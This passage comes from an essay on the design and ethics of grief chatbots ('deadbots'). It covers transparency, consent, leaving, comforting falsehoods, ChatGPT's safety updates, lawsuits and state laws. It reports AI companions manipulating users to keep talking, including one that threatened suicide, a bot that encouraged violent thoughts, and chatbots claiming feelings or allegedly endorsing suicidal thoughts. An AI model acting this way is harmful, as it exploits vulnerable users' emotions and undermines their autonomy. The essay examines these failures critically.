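A chatbot that never states a false fact can still give a false impression that it cares. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, call this affective misinformation, meaning emotional plausibility without emotional truth. They define emotional plausibility as the extent to which a reply feels attuned or human, whether or not the system understands anything. It overlaps with emotional fit, but a deadbot's wrong greeting could seem warm and human and still not sound like the dead man. Emotional truth is the user's continuing recognition that the system does not feel or understand, even if it is emotionally useful.

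To see how products create the impression, Bhat gave the same ten prompts, ranging from a question about the weather to "I'm feeling lonely", to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Pi, Character.AI and Replika in early 2025. She noted four recurring features: text that appears gradually as if someone were typing, warm and affirming language, names and biographies, and references to earlier conversations that resemble a friend's memory. The warmth did not depend on the subject, and a Character.AI bot responded to violent thoughts with encouragement. The audit covers 60 conversations interpreted by one researcher and doesn't measure what users believed.

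Bhat and Long propose five principles, most of which make a system seem less human. The right-hand column applies them to a deadbot.

| Principle | One of their examples | Possible use in a deadbot |
|---|---|---|
| Design for disillusionment | An icon beside an emotional sentence, explaining that the system has no inner state | The icon beside "I miss you" |
| Signal the synthetic | Replacing a name such as Claude with "Language Model Assistant" | "Simulation of Mum" instead of "Mum" |
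| Make uncertainty visible | Shading parts of an answer by confidence | "Her letters mention this once" |
| Expose the machine logic | A panel showing how a reply was formed | A link to the letter |
| Teach through the interface | Session summaries, and access to stored data | A list of what the bot claimed about the past that evening |

Bhat and Long say that they have not tested these features, and two of their examples would sometimes be untrue. One is a message that replies are "generated instantly but shown slowly". Language models produce text piece by piece, so the gradual display often reflects how the model works. The other is a note that a sentence came from "patterns in emotional support forums". A model usually can't trace a sentence to particular training texts, so the note would present a guess as the source. A deadbot that retrieves letters can identify its sources more reliably,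 because the software can record which passages it gave the model.

The label experiments raise a more basic difficulty for transparency. Nearly all participants knew they were talking to an AI, so they had at least the core of emotional truth, but the chatbots still influenced them. Bhat and Long partly anticipate this with the term relational misbelief, which means treating a system as if it cared while knowing that it doesn't. If people do this despite knowing that the system doesn't care, telling them more is unlikely to stop it, and changing what the system says is more likely to help. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) supports this. Over four weeks, models made more relationship-seeking increased users' attachment, including their sadness when conversations ended.

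Disclosing intentions also has more effect than disclosing what the system is. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with one. A third group read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim, and their views shifted by only 6.3 points. A memorial company that has instructed its bot to encourage longer conversations could make the equivalent disclosure by telling customers so. Such disclosure depends on the company telling the truth, so the researchers want it to be binding and open to audit.

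### Whether honesty spoils the comfort

Some users will object that transparency ruins what they came for. A participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a study of AI companionship, had lost their father, the one person who had really understood them ("My dad was my person"), and valued the AI's attentiveness even more because of that loss. An icon explaining that nothing lies behind that attention could feel cruel. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found in 2024 that people felt less heard by an AI's message when they knew an AI had written it. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) adds that standardised replies during distress can disrupt the authenticity users want.

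Yin's result may matter little to deadbot users, who know from the start what they are talking to. The banners in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment did not make people feel any less understood, even when the banners described the chatbot's flattery and its harms. Honesty can also be comforting. In *8bit-GPT* (2025), one person who talked to a chatbot on an obsolete Macintosh was reassured that it did not pretend to know everything. Varadarajan and colleagues' participants also rated honesty about uncertainty above warmth.

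The objection is strongest against features that interrupt. Telling a woman every few minutes that her simulated grandmother has no feelings would spoil the conversation and, on current evidence, do very little to protect her. Making the whole product mechanical has a similar drawback. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, many participants thought Wysa, a mental health chatbot, carried little risk of dependence because it seemed machine-like, but one also called its replies impersonal.

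Warmth does not require false claims, however. *Remini* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps relatives and partners reminisce together. The chatbot uses empathetic language without claiming to have emotions, although some participants found its phrasing stiff. The simulated grandmother was also warm without making false claims when it apologised that it could only hug "in emptiness".

Provenance marks can be less obtrusive than any of these. Terms of affection need no mark, because they make no claim about the past. A faint underline would be enough for claims that do, and the user could tap it to see the source letter. Many people won't tap, and those who most want to believe may be the least likely to. The software could therefore also keep the marks in the saved transcript. If the son rereads the conversation ten years later and no longer remembers which parts the bot made up, he will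 still see the date of the letter next to his mother's words.

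## User autonomy: consent, control and leaving

A mourner who can't correct a deadbot, switch parts of it off or stop using it gains little from knowing which of its sentences come from real letters. Autonomy means being able to decide for one's own reasons, with enough information and a real chance to refuse or stop.

Giving users what they ask for does not always respect their autonomy. A widower may ask his simulated wife for one more message every night while wishing he could stop, and a product that always obliges makes stopping harder. Leaving users alone is not enough either. If a company never asks, warns or offers alternatives, a woman may upload her mother's diaries without knowing who can read them, and so without making an informed decision.

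Some replies support autonomy directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can weaken people's control over their own lives, classifies replies that return a decision to the user, such as "What matters most to you here?" If a woman asks her simulated father whether to sell his house, that is better than a yes or a no. (It is a poor answer if she only wants to know how to find an estate agent.)

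### Whose choices count

A deadbot involves at least the person it imitates, the person who supplies the messages and recordings, and the person who talks to it. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) uses three invented products to show how these people's interests can conflict. All three products were technically possible and legal at the time.

A woman called Bianca uses the first product, MaNana, to make a bot of her grandmother Laura from old messages. She has the free version, which carries advertising. While she is cooking carbonara from Laura's recipe, the bot suggests ordering it from a delivery service. Bianca feels that she has disrespected Laura, who died before anyone could ask her about such a bot. Bianca can delete her account but not the bot.

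Paren't is a service for bereaved children. A dying mother, Anna, spends months training a bot for her eight-year-old son, Sam, with her husband's agreement. When Sam speaks of her in the past tense, the bot corrects him: "Mom will always be there for you." Later it describes meeting him in person. Both parents consented, but Sam was too young to. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska conclude that only adults should have access to such services.

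The third product is Stay. Henry, who is 67 and in palliative care, spends his last weeks secretly making a bot of himself. He wants his grandchildren to know him, and he thinks the bot would be a good way to say goodbye to his adult children. He names those children, Rebecca and Simon, as its users without asking them.

A few days after the funeral, both receive an email with a link. Rebecca finds the bot surprisingly comforting. Simon would rather grieve in his own way and ignores it, so Stay sends him reminders and updates, including emails the bot writes as his father. The daily conversations begin to exhaust Rebecca. She thinks about suspending her account but feels guilty, because her father wanted her to use it, and she worries about what would happen to the bot. With a therapist's encouragement, and after a long talk with Simon, she asks the company to deactivate it. The company refuses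 because Henry paid for twenty years in advance and switching the bot off would break its contract with him.

Stay did exactly what Henry paid for and could claim to have respected his autonomy, but his right to leave a message doesn't oblige his children to read it. If Henry had left a letter, Simon could have kept it in a drawer for ten years. Stay responded to Simon's silence by writing again.

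Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose a principle of mutual consent, under which both the person imitated and the people meant to talk to the bot must agree. Users should be able to withdraw at any time, through a procedure that gives them some closure. The bot should stay on its own platform and send no notifications outside it. Companies should also retire a bot respectfully when the person who supplied the data asks, or after long disuse. In the University of Cambridge's summary of the paper, Hollanek suggests this could be done with a digital funeral.

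If the dead person never gave an opinion, the two researchers would not ban the bot, partly because a company could hardly verify consent. They would have the company ask whoever is making the bot questions as they build it, such as whether the dead person ever said how they wanted to be remembered. This protects the dead only weakly, because a grandchild who badly wants the bot can answer no and carry on. The law adds little protection. According to *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025), the EU's data protection regulation excludes the data of the dead, and *The Law of Digital Resurrection* (2025) notes that the law has yet to recognise a "digital right to be dead".

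They also reject a proposal to regulate deadbots as medical devices. It would cover only bots meant to help with grief, and Bianca, seven years after Laura's death, was no longer grieving.

The scenarios are fiction, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. Mutual consent is also hard to get after a death, because an email asking Simon whether he wants to talk to his dead father is already an intrusion. The best time to ask him is while Henry is alive, when Simon can say no in person and Henry can record some stories for him instead.

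The bot may also affect other relatives who never use it. Henry's emails might discuss Simon's divorce, and the bot could bring it up with Rebecca's children. *Beloved Afterlives* proposes that affected people should be able to ask for notice, review, correction or selective removal, though they would not all have an equal veto. Its audit of 93 memorial and related systems found little public information about objections for 82 of them, and little about deletion or export for 77. The audit covered only public pages, so some companies may offer more than they advertise, but a relative without an account has only those pages to rely on.

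Consent also goes out of date when a product changes. A man who agreed to a text chatbot in 2024 has not agreed to the talking video avatar that the company adds in 2030.

### Control during use

Most consent decisions should be separate. *Afterglow* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), an account of designing a pet memorial app, distinguishes permission to contribute a photograph, to generate something from it and to share the result. In the prototype, however, a single uploader decided everything, and one screen made new posts public by default. With a deadbot, users could choose separately whether it imitates the dead person's voice, speaks in the first person or sends unprompted messages. For example, a daughter might want to search her father's letters but never hear a synthetic version of him.

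The software also needs to store factual corrections, such as "You never called me that", separately from wishes, such as "be gentler than you were". Otherwise the daughter's wish becomes part of her father's record, and she may already be idealising him. Keeping two lists would let her have the gentler conversation without making his record inaccurate, and would let her brother see what she changed.

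Time limits work only if the software obeys them. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) compared how AI companions and assistants that can initiate contact respond to a refusal. N.E.K.O pauses contact after the user says goodbye. Leon uses a model to judge whether a reply is a refusal and, if so, makes similar suggestions less often. GAIA has only a prompt instruction not to repeat declined offers, which works as long as the model follows it. Rebecca Nolan found that such instructions can fail, so the program's code should enforce a mourner's "not tonight".

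Some commercial companions press people to stay. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had had a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. The study is too small to establish how common this is, and chat excerpts can't show whether a company asked for the behaviour or the model learned it from fiction. A deadbot wouldn't need threats to keep someone talking, because "I'll be waiting up for you" would be enough for a daughter who already feels that she neglected her father.

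Users seem to value being able to delete their data more than any other control. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) audited 87 chatbot apps, identified nine privacy and security controls, and recruited 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each participant considered four of the controls. For each one, they imagined a new chatbot with that control and rated how it would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel and how much they would expect the chatbot to help.

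The table gives odds ratios comparing eight controls with a ninth, deleting selected conversations. A ratio of 0.25 means the odds of a higher rating were a quarter of those for deletion.

| Control | Willingness to use | Feeling protected | Expected help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete account and all data | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Anonymous chat | No clear difference | 0.62 | No clear difference |
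| Turn memory on or off | 0.40 | 0.32 | No clear difference |
| Extra identity check at login | 0.40 | No clear difference | 0.57 |
| Use without logging in | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Control who can see chats | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Opt out of AI training | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Process chats on own device | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The paper sometimes describes the low-scoring controls as reducing people's willingness to use a chatbot. The figures show only that these controls scored lower than deletion, and an opt-out from training may still be better than no opt-out. Many participants also misunderstood the technical controls, which limits how much choice those controls can give them. One participant thought that on-device processing meant they could continue the chat on another device.

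About a third of participants (32.8%) said that controls such as deletion would let them speak more openly, and a similar share (34.2%) doubted that the controls would work as promised. Forty people said both. A deletion button that doesn't work is worse than none, because people will confide more in a company that keeps everything. Participants were imagining a chatbot rather than using one while distressed, so their real behaviour might differ.

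One participant's greatest fear was that they would die and a loved one would read their most private conversations. A relative could use those conversations to build a deadbot, so deleting them is also a choice about being recreated after death.

### Leaving

In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied what happens when relationships with AI companions end, whether because the user leaves or because a company changes or closes the service. They collected 307,717 posts from five Reddit communities, used a language model to find those that might concern an ending, and analysed about 800 by hand.

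Users who thought a change could be undone often got stuck trying to undo it. One kept loading archives of old conversations into the chatbot, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again". Users who had chosen the ending themselves expressed more closure, even when it hurt. One had set rules, including no replacement character and no "one last message".

Something other than choosing the ending may have helped the people who left. They may have been less attached or had more support, and the posts don't follow anyone over time. Still, the uncertainty that trapped the others could easily arise with a deadbot. If an update changes a simulated father's manner overnight, his daughter has to work out whether he has gone again or whether the right settings would bring him back.

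Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose that companions should offer clear endings, help users return to the rest of their lives, treat role-play as practice for real conversations and steer users towards other people. Their prototypes depict the companion as a cloud because people expect clouds to disperse. On one screen, a user who has just contacted a friend is invited to consider ending the relationship with the companion, and on another the companion proposes the ending itself. Nobody has tested these designs, and having the companion propose the ending fits poorly with the finding that people coped better with endings they had chosen. The researchers doubt whether their approach respects users who prefer AI relationships.

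That screen would be worse in a deadbot. If a simulated mother suggests that it is time to part, that is a new claim about what the real mother would have wanted, and her son may take it as rejection. The company should explain in its own words how to leave, and the bot should say goodbye only if the son asks it to.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also want companies to phase changes in gradually and let users export their records. Exports can feed the cycle of repair, as the archives did for that user. For a mourner, the most useful export is probably the original letters and recordings with a labelled transcript, which keep their value without a bot.

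Leaving is also hard if staying away feels like neglect. Shi and DiFranzo designed Afterglow, a pet memorial app, around this problem. They first surveyed 57 people. Of the 32 who had lost a pet, 21 wanted to watch a pet living its own life, and 16 wanted deeper conversation or companionship. The app had a private cottage for memories, a river for messages between mourners, a forest where people could water trees in one another's memorials, and a post office for occasional letters in the pet's voice.

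Twenty bereaved pet owners discussed the app in six one-hour online roundtables. Ten saw an early version and later a revised one, and the other ten saw only the revised one. One participant did not want to feed or stroke a virtual dog, because after a busy spell away "I would feel guilty, as though I had neglected them again". The participant hoped to return one day and find the dog happy. Shi and DiFranzo call the pressure this participant feared *coercive retention*. Their answer, *Designing for Goodbye*, is to keep the memorial available without making continued use a condition of care. In the revised version, nothing decayed while the user was away, but ways to pause, export or close a memory were only proposals.

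A ritual becomes a chore when there is a penalty for missing it. Small activities were not a problem in themselves, since another participant expected to open the app often, check for a message, water the tree and close it again. Half the participants would have waited one to three months after the death before starting, and 15 of the 20 imagined using the app for between several months and a year. A company that sells long subscriptions in the week of the funeral ignores both preferences.

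The revised version told users that the pet's letters were symbolic, but that notice alone wasn't enough because the model was still instructed to write as if the animal were near. The evidence for the design is also slight. Nobody used the app between sessions, and one researcher designed it, ran every roundtable, took the only notes and analysed them. All the participants were Asian and aged 18 to 35, and 17 were women.

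### Refusing a comforting falsehood

Suppose a man stayed at work on the day his mother died. His sister was with her, and has told him that their mother kept asking for him. A month later he asks a deadbot to tell him, as his mother, that she slept all day and never asked. He knows that this is untrue. The case for doing as he asks runs like this:

1. He is a competent adult.
2. He knows that the statement is false.
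3. The choice mainly affects him.
4. A company should not override such a choice for the person's own good.
5. The deadbot should therefore say it.

Most mourners are competent, and a company that assumed otherwise would insult them. But a mourner may make a request at three in the morning after a week without sleep. As a mild check, the system could suggest that he decide tomorrow. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) recommends similar soft paternalism for requests to share brain data. The system warns the user or suggests a less invasive option, rather than simply blocking the request.

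On the night he asks, he knows that the statement is false, but years later he may have forgotten where it came from. His sister's account of that day gives him some protection, if they still talk about it.

She is also the main reason to doubt that the choice affects only him. She sat through those hours, and if he comes to half believe the kinder version, she may lose the one person she could talk to about them. Their mother has a stake too, since the new version erases her last wish.

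A company that declines to generate a sentence doesn't stop a user from writing it or going elsewhere, so refusal is milder than a ban. It can still be paternalistic. A bookseller who, for a widow's own good, won't sell her a sad novel is treating her like a child, even if there is another shop next door.

People who put respect for choice first would grant the request if the idea was his, he understood what he was asking for and he could delete the result. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) reaches a similar position from the idea of a fiduciary, someone with a duty to act in another person's interests, such as a trustee. Such an agent would still give people information that might harm them, for example about vaping. It could refuse egregious acts, but a kind lie about a deathbed is far from egregious.

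If the aim is to protect vulnerable users, whether an AI may tell a comforting lie about a death depends on who is asking. The lie might do most people no harm, but a man who is considering suicide to join his mother should not be told that her death was like falling asleep. A company rarely knows which customers are vulnerable, so this view favours a rule against inventing facts about a death for anyone, with exceptions left to therapists who know the patient. Most users would then lose something harmless. It is also unclear who should make such a rule. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that supports human flourishing, leaves open whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define what is good for people. Companies have a weak claim to that role when they profit from the customer's continued use.

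A bot that speaks as a dead person can sometimes tell a comforting lie without being disloyal to them. Religion Unplugged's *Making AI Dead Facsimiles Raises Ethical Quandaries* points out that we can only infer what the dead would have agreed to from how they lived and the views they expressed. Many mothers would tell a grieving son such a lie, but one who prided herself on bluntness would hate to have a bot tell it in her name. Loyalty to her therefore requires evidence of what she was like. People who make their own bots could settle this in advance by stating whether the bot may invent things to comfort their families.

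This approach gives almost no guidance for pets. Shi and DiFranzo staged a scene for their roundtables in which a dead pet assured its owner that euthanasia had been the right decision. They report that participants wanted reassurance but also felt that moral certainty from a machine was hollow. They would leave that judgment to people with the standing to make it, presumably including the vet who treated the animal.

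On balance, a designer may refuse to let the deadbot present the lie as the mother's own memory, mainly because of the sister and because of what the son may believe in ten years. The designer should still offer him comfort. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that making an avatar could itself be a therapeutic exercise, like drawing the dead person or keeping a scrapbook. Similarly, the software could help him write the day as he wishes it had gone and save it as a story under his own name. He may rightly object that this is not the same as hearing her say it, so the refusal is still a real loss to him.

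## Human-centred principles applied in practice

Most general guidance for designers of generative AI assumes a user with a task to finish. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024) sets out six principles, with four strategies for each. The team, mostly from IBM Research, based a first version on earlier studies and commercial products. Eighteen design practitioners then found 286 examples of the strategies in nine products, including ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the music generator AIVA. None of the nine was made for grief or emotional support, and each principle applies differently when the user is mourning or in distress.

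### What grief changes in the six principles

*Design for generative variability* addresses the fact that a model can answer the same request differently each time. Image generators show several pictures at once, which suits someone choosing a logo. But if a daughter asks her simulated father whether he was proud of her and gets four answers, she either sees that the software has no answer or picks the answer she would have liked to hear from him. Variation is more useful to her when the software uses it to check facts before replying. It can generate five answers to a factual question and decline to answer if they disagree. This would have caught the three different wrong birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, but it won't catch a made-up answer that the model repeats every time.

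*Design for mental models* means helping people understand the system well enough to use it. Weisz and colleagues write that the user's picture of the system has to be useful but need not be accurate. A conversation with a deadbot flows best when the user believes the dead person is on the other end, so the belief that is most useful for conversation is also badly inaccurate. The check they suggest still works: designers ask users how the system knew something, and the answers show what users believe. A memorial company could ask a customer how the bot knew what her mother thought of the wedding. A reply such as "She must have told someone" would be worrying, because it would suggest that the customer takes the bot's output for her mother's real opinion.

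One recommendation under *design for appropriate trust and reliance* is friction, meaning steps that slow people down at important decisions. A programmer makes such a decision when accepting a piece of code, but a mourner mostly makes hers outside the app, when she rings the undertaker or tells her brother what the bot said. Slowing down every reply would spoil the conversation without affecting those decisions. Friction therefore belongs where words leave the chat, for instance when she copies or shares a reply, and on questions about burial or money. Four of the 18 practitioners thought this principle irrelevant to their product. All four had looked at image or music generators, where relying too much on the output seemed less of a concern. It can still be a concern when an image generator repairs a portrait of a grandmother, because her grandchildren may take the face as hers.

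Under the same principle, designers should make the AI's role clear, because a human name, a human-like avatar, the word "I" or an animated typing bubble can make people think they are dealing with a person. A deadbot may use all of these on purpose, so the AI's role has to be explained from outside the character, in a plainly different voice.

The principle *Design for co-creation* calls for giving users controls over what the model makes. AIVA, for example, lets people choose the emotion of a piece of music. A similar setting on a simulation of a user's late father would misrepresent a real person, so the system needs to store the user's wishes about him separately from the facts. Joint editing suits a eulogy or a life story much better, because the user will be its named author.

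*Design for imperfection* includes a button to regenerate a poor output and a thumbs up or down that helps to train the model. Regenerating can replace a bad logo, but it could not undo the harm to Christi Angel of reading that her partner was "in hell". Ratings are also risky training data here. Many mourners would give a thumbs up to "I was always proud of you" whether or not any letter supports it, so training on those ratings would reward the model for making things up. Buttons for "this never happened" and "she wouldn't have said that" would collect more useful feedback.

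The remaining principle, *design responsibly*, involves balancing the values of everyone involved. Weisz and colleagues list users, the people who build the product and those who buy it. Grief products also affect the dead person and relatives who never use the app. Weisz and colleagues ask designers to decide whether to expose or restrict unplanned abilities. Such abilities may be welcome in a general chatbot, but a funeral-planning assistant that users can persuade to play the deceased is a deadbot without a deadbot's safeguards. Weisz and colleagues also warn against using generative AI where people don't need it.

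### A bereavement service with no generated text

*Integrating an ethic of care into the design of digital bereavement services* (Cook, Caldwell and Richards, 2026) describes a prototype service, designed by a team at the University of Suffolk, that directs bereaved people to suitable support without generating content. It asks a few questions about the kind of help someone wants and then lists organisations. The team judged it by four elements of care from the political theorist Joan Tronto: noticing what people need, taking responsibility for the effects of one's choices, being competent to help, and adapting to how people respond.

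Nine bereaved people aged 32 to 61 took part between April and November 2024. They had lost a child, spouse, parent or grandparent. Two had been bereaved for less than a year and two for more than 25 years. Three commented on early sketches and a rough interactive version, and the other six then tried set tasks on a later prototype. The researchers took care over how they ran the study as well as what they designed. They made no recordings in the early sessions, used invented scenarios so that nobody had to relive their own loss, and gave everyone details of support services before, during and after each session. They set no minimum time since the death, because they thought a minimum would treat adults like children.

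Many of the comments were about single words. When one screen asked what people would "like", a participant called Kelly objected, "I'm not placing an order." Another, Sophia, pointed out that what she liked now might not be what she liked later. The team then used "like" and "prefer" sparingly. Sophia also couldn't tell whether an option for when "things can't wait" meant feeling overwhelmed or being a danger to herself, so the team put directions to emergency services on the opening page. After she described being "stuck in a loop", they removed a feature that sent uncertain users back through the questions.

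Cook and colleagues conclude that such changes substantially improved how supportive and usable the prototype seemed, but the results of their second round were more mixed. Only one of the six participants noticed the emergency link. The title "My grief" made one man feel worse, another man said a later screen was like ordering from Amazon, and two people noticed that the Samaritans, a British crisis line, was missing from the list. Nobody compared the old and new versions side by side, and eight of the nine participants described themselves as highly confident with technology. The study is still very useful as a list of things that go wrong.

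These faults survived in a few screens of fixed text that the designers had months to think about. A generative tool writes new sentences for every user, so nobody can test each one. That is a good reason to keep the most sensitive text fixed, such as the crisis message and the explanation of what happens to someone's data, and to test it with bereaved people. Because the link went unnoticed, safety tests should also check whether people see the crisis line, not only whether the tool includes one.

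### OpenAI's sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to the default model of ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. The update covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For each area, the company defined in detail the warning signs and what makes a reply good or bad, asked outside clinicians to check the definitions, trained the model accordingly and measured the results. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's.

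| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated fall in substandard replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies on hard cases, rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated score on hard cases, August to October | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

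Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculates that these small shares amount to about 560,000 people a week showing signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million expressing suicidal intent.

The rows in the table measure different things. The reductions in real use are relative, and OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate. If 10% of replies in these conversations used to be substandard, 3.5% still are, and if 1% were, about 0.35% still are. OpenAI also uses its own definition of "substandard".

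The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Suppose two equally good models each fail a random 10% of prompts. On a test made only of prompts the first model failed, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%. Some of the rise from 27% to 92% may have arisen this way. The clinicians' ratings seem a better guide, although they compare the update with GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of replies. If each approved half the replies, they would agree on 50% by chance, which would put their actual agreement about halfway between chance and perfect.

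The update did not improve factual accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, OpenAI reports that the share of fabricated answers rose from 49% to 52%. A model can become much safer for people in distress and still be just as likely to invent a grandmother's birthplace. A grief product needs improvements in both safety and accuracy.

Two of the company's sample replies show how hard it is to define a good answer. In one, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply recognises his fear, states flatly that no outside force can do this, offers breathing exercises and asks what frightens him most. Many clinicians would be less quick to contradict him. In the other, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, and the chatbot rightly encourages human company. But it begins by saying it is "really glad you enjoy talking with me",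 which claims a feeling in a reply meant to discourage attachment.

OpenAI also announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, whatever model the user had chosen. In its tests, reasoning models had followed safety rules more consistently. If a woman has set up a model to sound like her mother, the switch could change that voice just as she breaks down. This matters less if the software has already dropped the character, but it should still tell her what has changed.

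OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the first of two features the company added in May 2026 that affect people in crisis. An adult user can nominate one person, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that the contact may be alerted and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, which they aim to do within an hour, and only they can trigger the alert. The alert mentions in general terms that self-harm came up, without quoting the chat. Either person can withdraw at any time.

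A trusted-contact setting respects autonomy unusually well, because people choose their contact while they are calm and the contact has to agree. But people who avoid confiding in relatives for fear of being a burden may never sign up. A widower's trusted contact may also well be the wife who has just died, so the software should ask him to check the setting when he mentions her death.

The other feature deals with danger that builds up slowly. In OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model writes short notes about earlier signs of risk. The company keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. Safe replies to suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across separate ones. Without the starting scores, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or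 from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a note that wrongly records a suicide attempt could make later replies needlessly guarded.

### The lawsuits

Families began suing OpenAI before most of these changes. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California court coordinated 12 cases in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

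Liability depends largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless, while people suing over a service usually have to prove negligence. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families argue that putting emotional intimacy before safety is a design defect. If they win, companies will have to justify warmth as a design decision, much as carmakers have to justify where they put the fuel tank.

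State governments are using a different argument. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, following one by Florida in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also allege that the products make users dependent through sycophancy and imitated emotion. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks people to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out much of a complex case. That is a fair point about any single death, but a weaker answer to the states, whose case rests largely on what the company told the public.

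### What memorial companies promise

Memorial companies publish much less about how they work, but their advertising is easy to find. In November 2025 the app 2wai released a video in which a pregnant woman talks to an avatar of her dead mother on her phone. The avatar later reads to the baby and chats with him as a schoolboy. When he is grown up, he tells it that he is going to be a father. The slogan was that three minutes of footage can last forever.

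Three minutes of video may capture a face, a voice and a few habits of speech, but it contains almost no biography. Unless the family adds more, nearly everything this grandmother tells her grandson about herself over thirty years would be invented, and he could not notice because he never met her.

A start-up also can't keep a promise of "forever", because the service lasts only as long as the company does. Controls are harder to compare than promises because few public pages have much information about deletion or export, according to the audit in *Beloved Afterlives*. Before uploading anything, a careful buyer could ask the company whether the bot will ever say that it doesn't know, how to delete it, and what the family keeps if the company closes.

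### What state laws now require

Several American states passed laws in 2025 that turn some good practice into a duty.

| State | Law | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York | AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services; regular notices that the companion isn't human |
| California | Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026 | A published protocol on suicide and self-harm; an AI notice wherever a reasonable person could be misled; break reminders for users known to be minors |
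| Illinois | Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025 | No therapy by AI; licensed therapists may use it for administrative and supporting work |
| Nevada | Assembly Bill 406, in force since July 2025 | Nobody may offer or advertise an AI system as a provider of professional mental health care |
| Utah | House Bill 452, in force since May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI and identify advertising, and their suppliers may not sell users' identifiable health information |

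Whether the companion chatbot laws in New York and California cover a deadbot depends on its design. New York's definition covers systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue, so a simulated father that only answers questions might fall outside it. California's broader definition covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which describes most deadbots with a memory.

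Both laws require notices, which do little for someone who built the bot herself. The crisis protocols matter more, but a company can have a protocol that works badly. Unlike New York, California requires companies to report each year on their crisis referrals, starting in July 2027. It also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas the attorney general enforces New York's law.

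Illinois bars therapists from letting an AI communicate therapeutically with clients. The supervised deadbots that Hatherley and colleagues favour are therefore probably illegal there, while an unsupervised app marketed as a keepsake is not. The law does serve its purpose, which was to prevent companies from selling a chatbot as a cheap therapist.

None of the five laws requires a deadbot to show which statements come from the dead person's records, stops it from inventing memories, or gives relatives a way to object, so for now these protections depend on the designer.

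### An invented example: a tool that drafts eulogies

The company, family and results in this example are invented. A small company wants to turn a family's notes into a eulogy. Ruth has died, and her three children send in notes about her. The eldest, Daniel, will speak at the funeral on Friday.

The team first lists what could go wrong, using the five-level severity scale on which 1 is the worst.

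| Error | Example | Severity | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed danger | Daniel writes "I'll be with you soon, Mum", and the tool makes it the closing line | 1 | No |
| Exposed secret | The draft mentions a rift that a sister described in confidence | 2 or 3 | Not after eighty people have heard it |
| Invented memory | The draft gives Ruth last words that nobody heard | 3 | Partly |
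| Missing person | The draft leaves out a stepson | 3 | Partly, with an apology |
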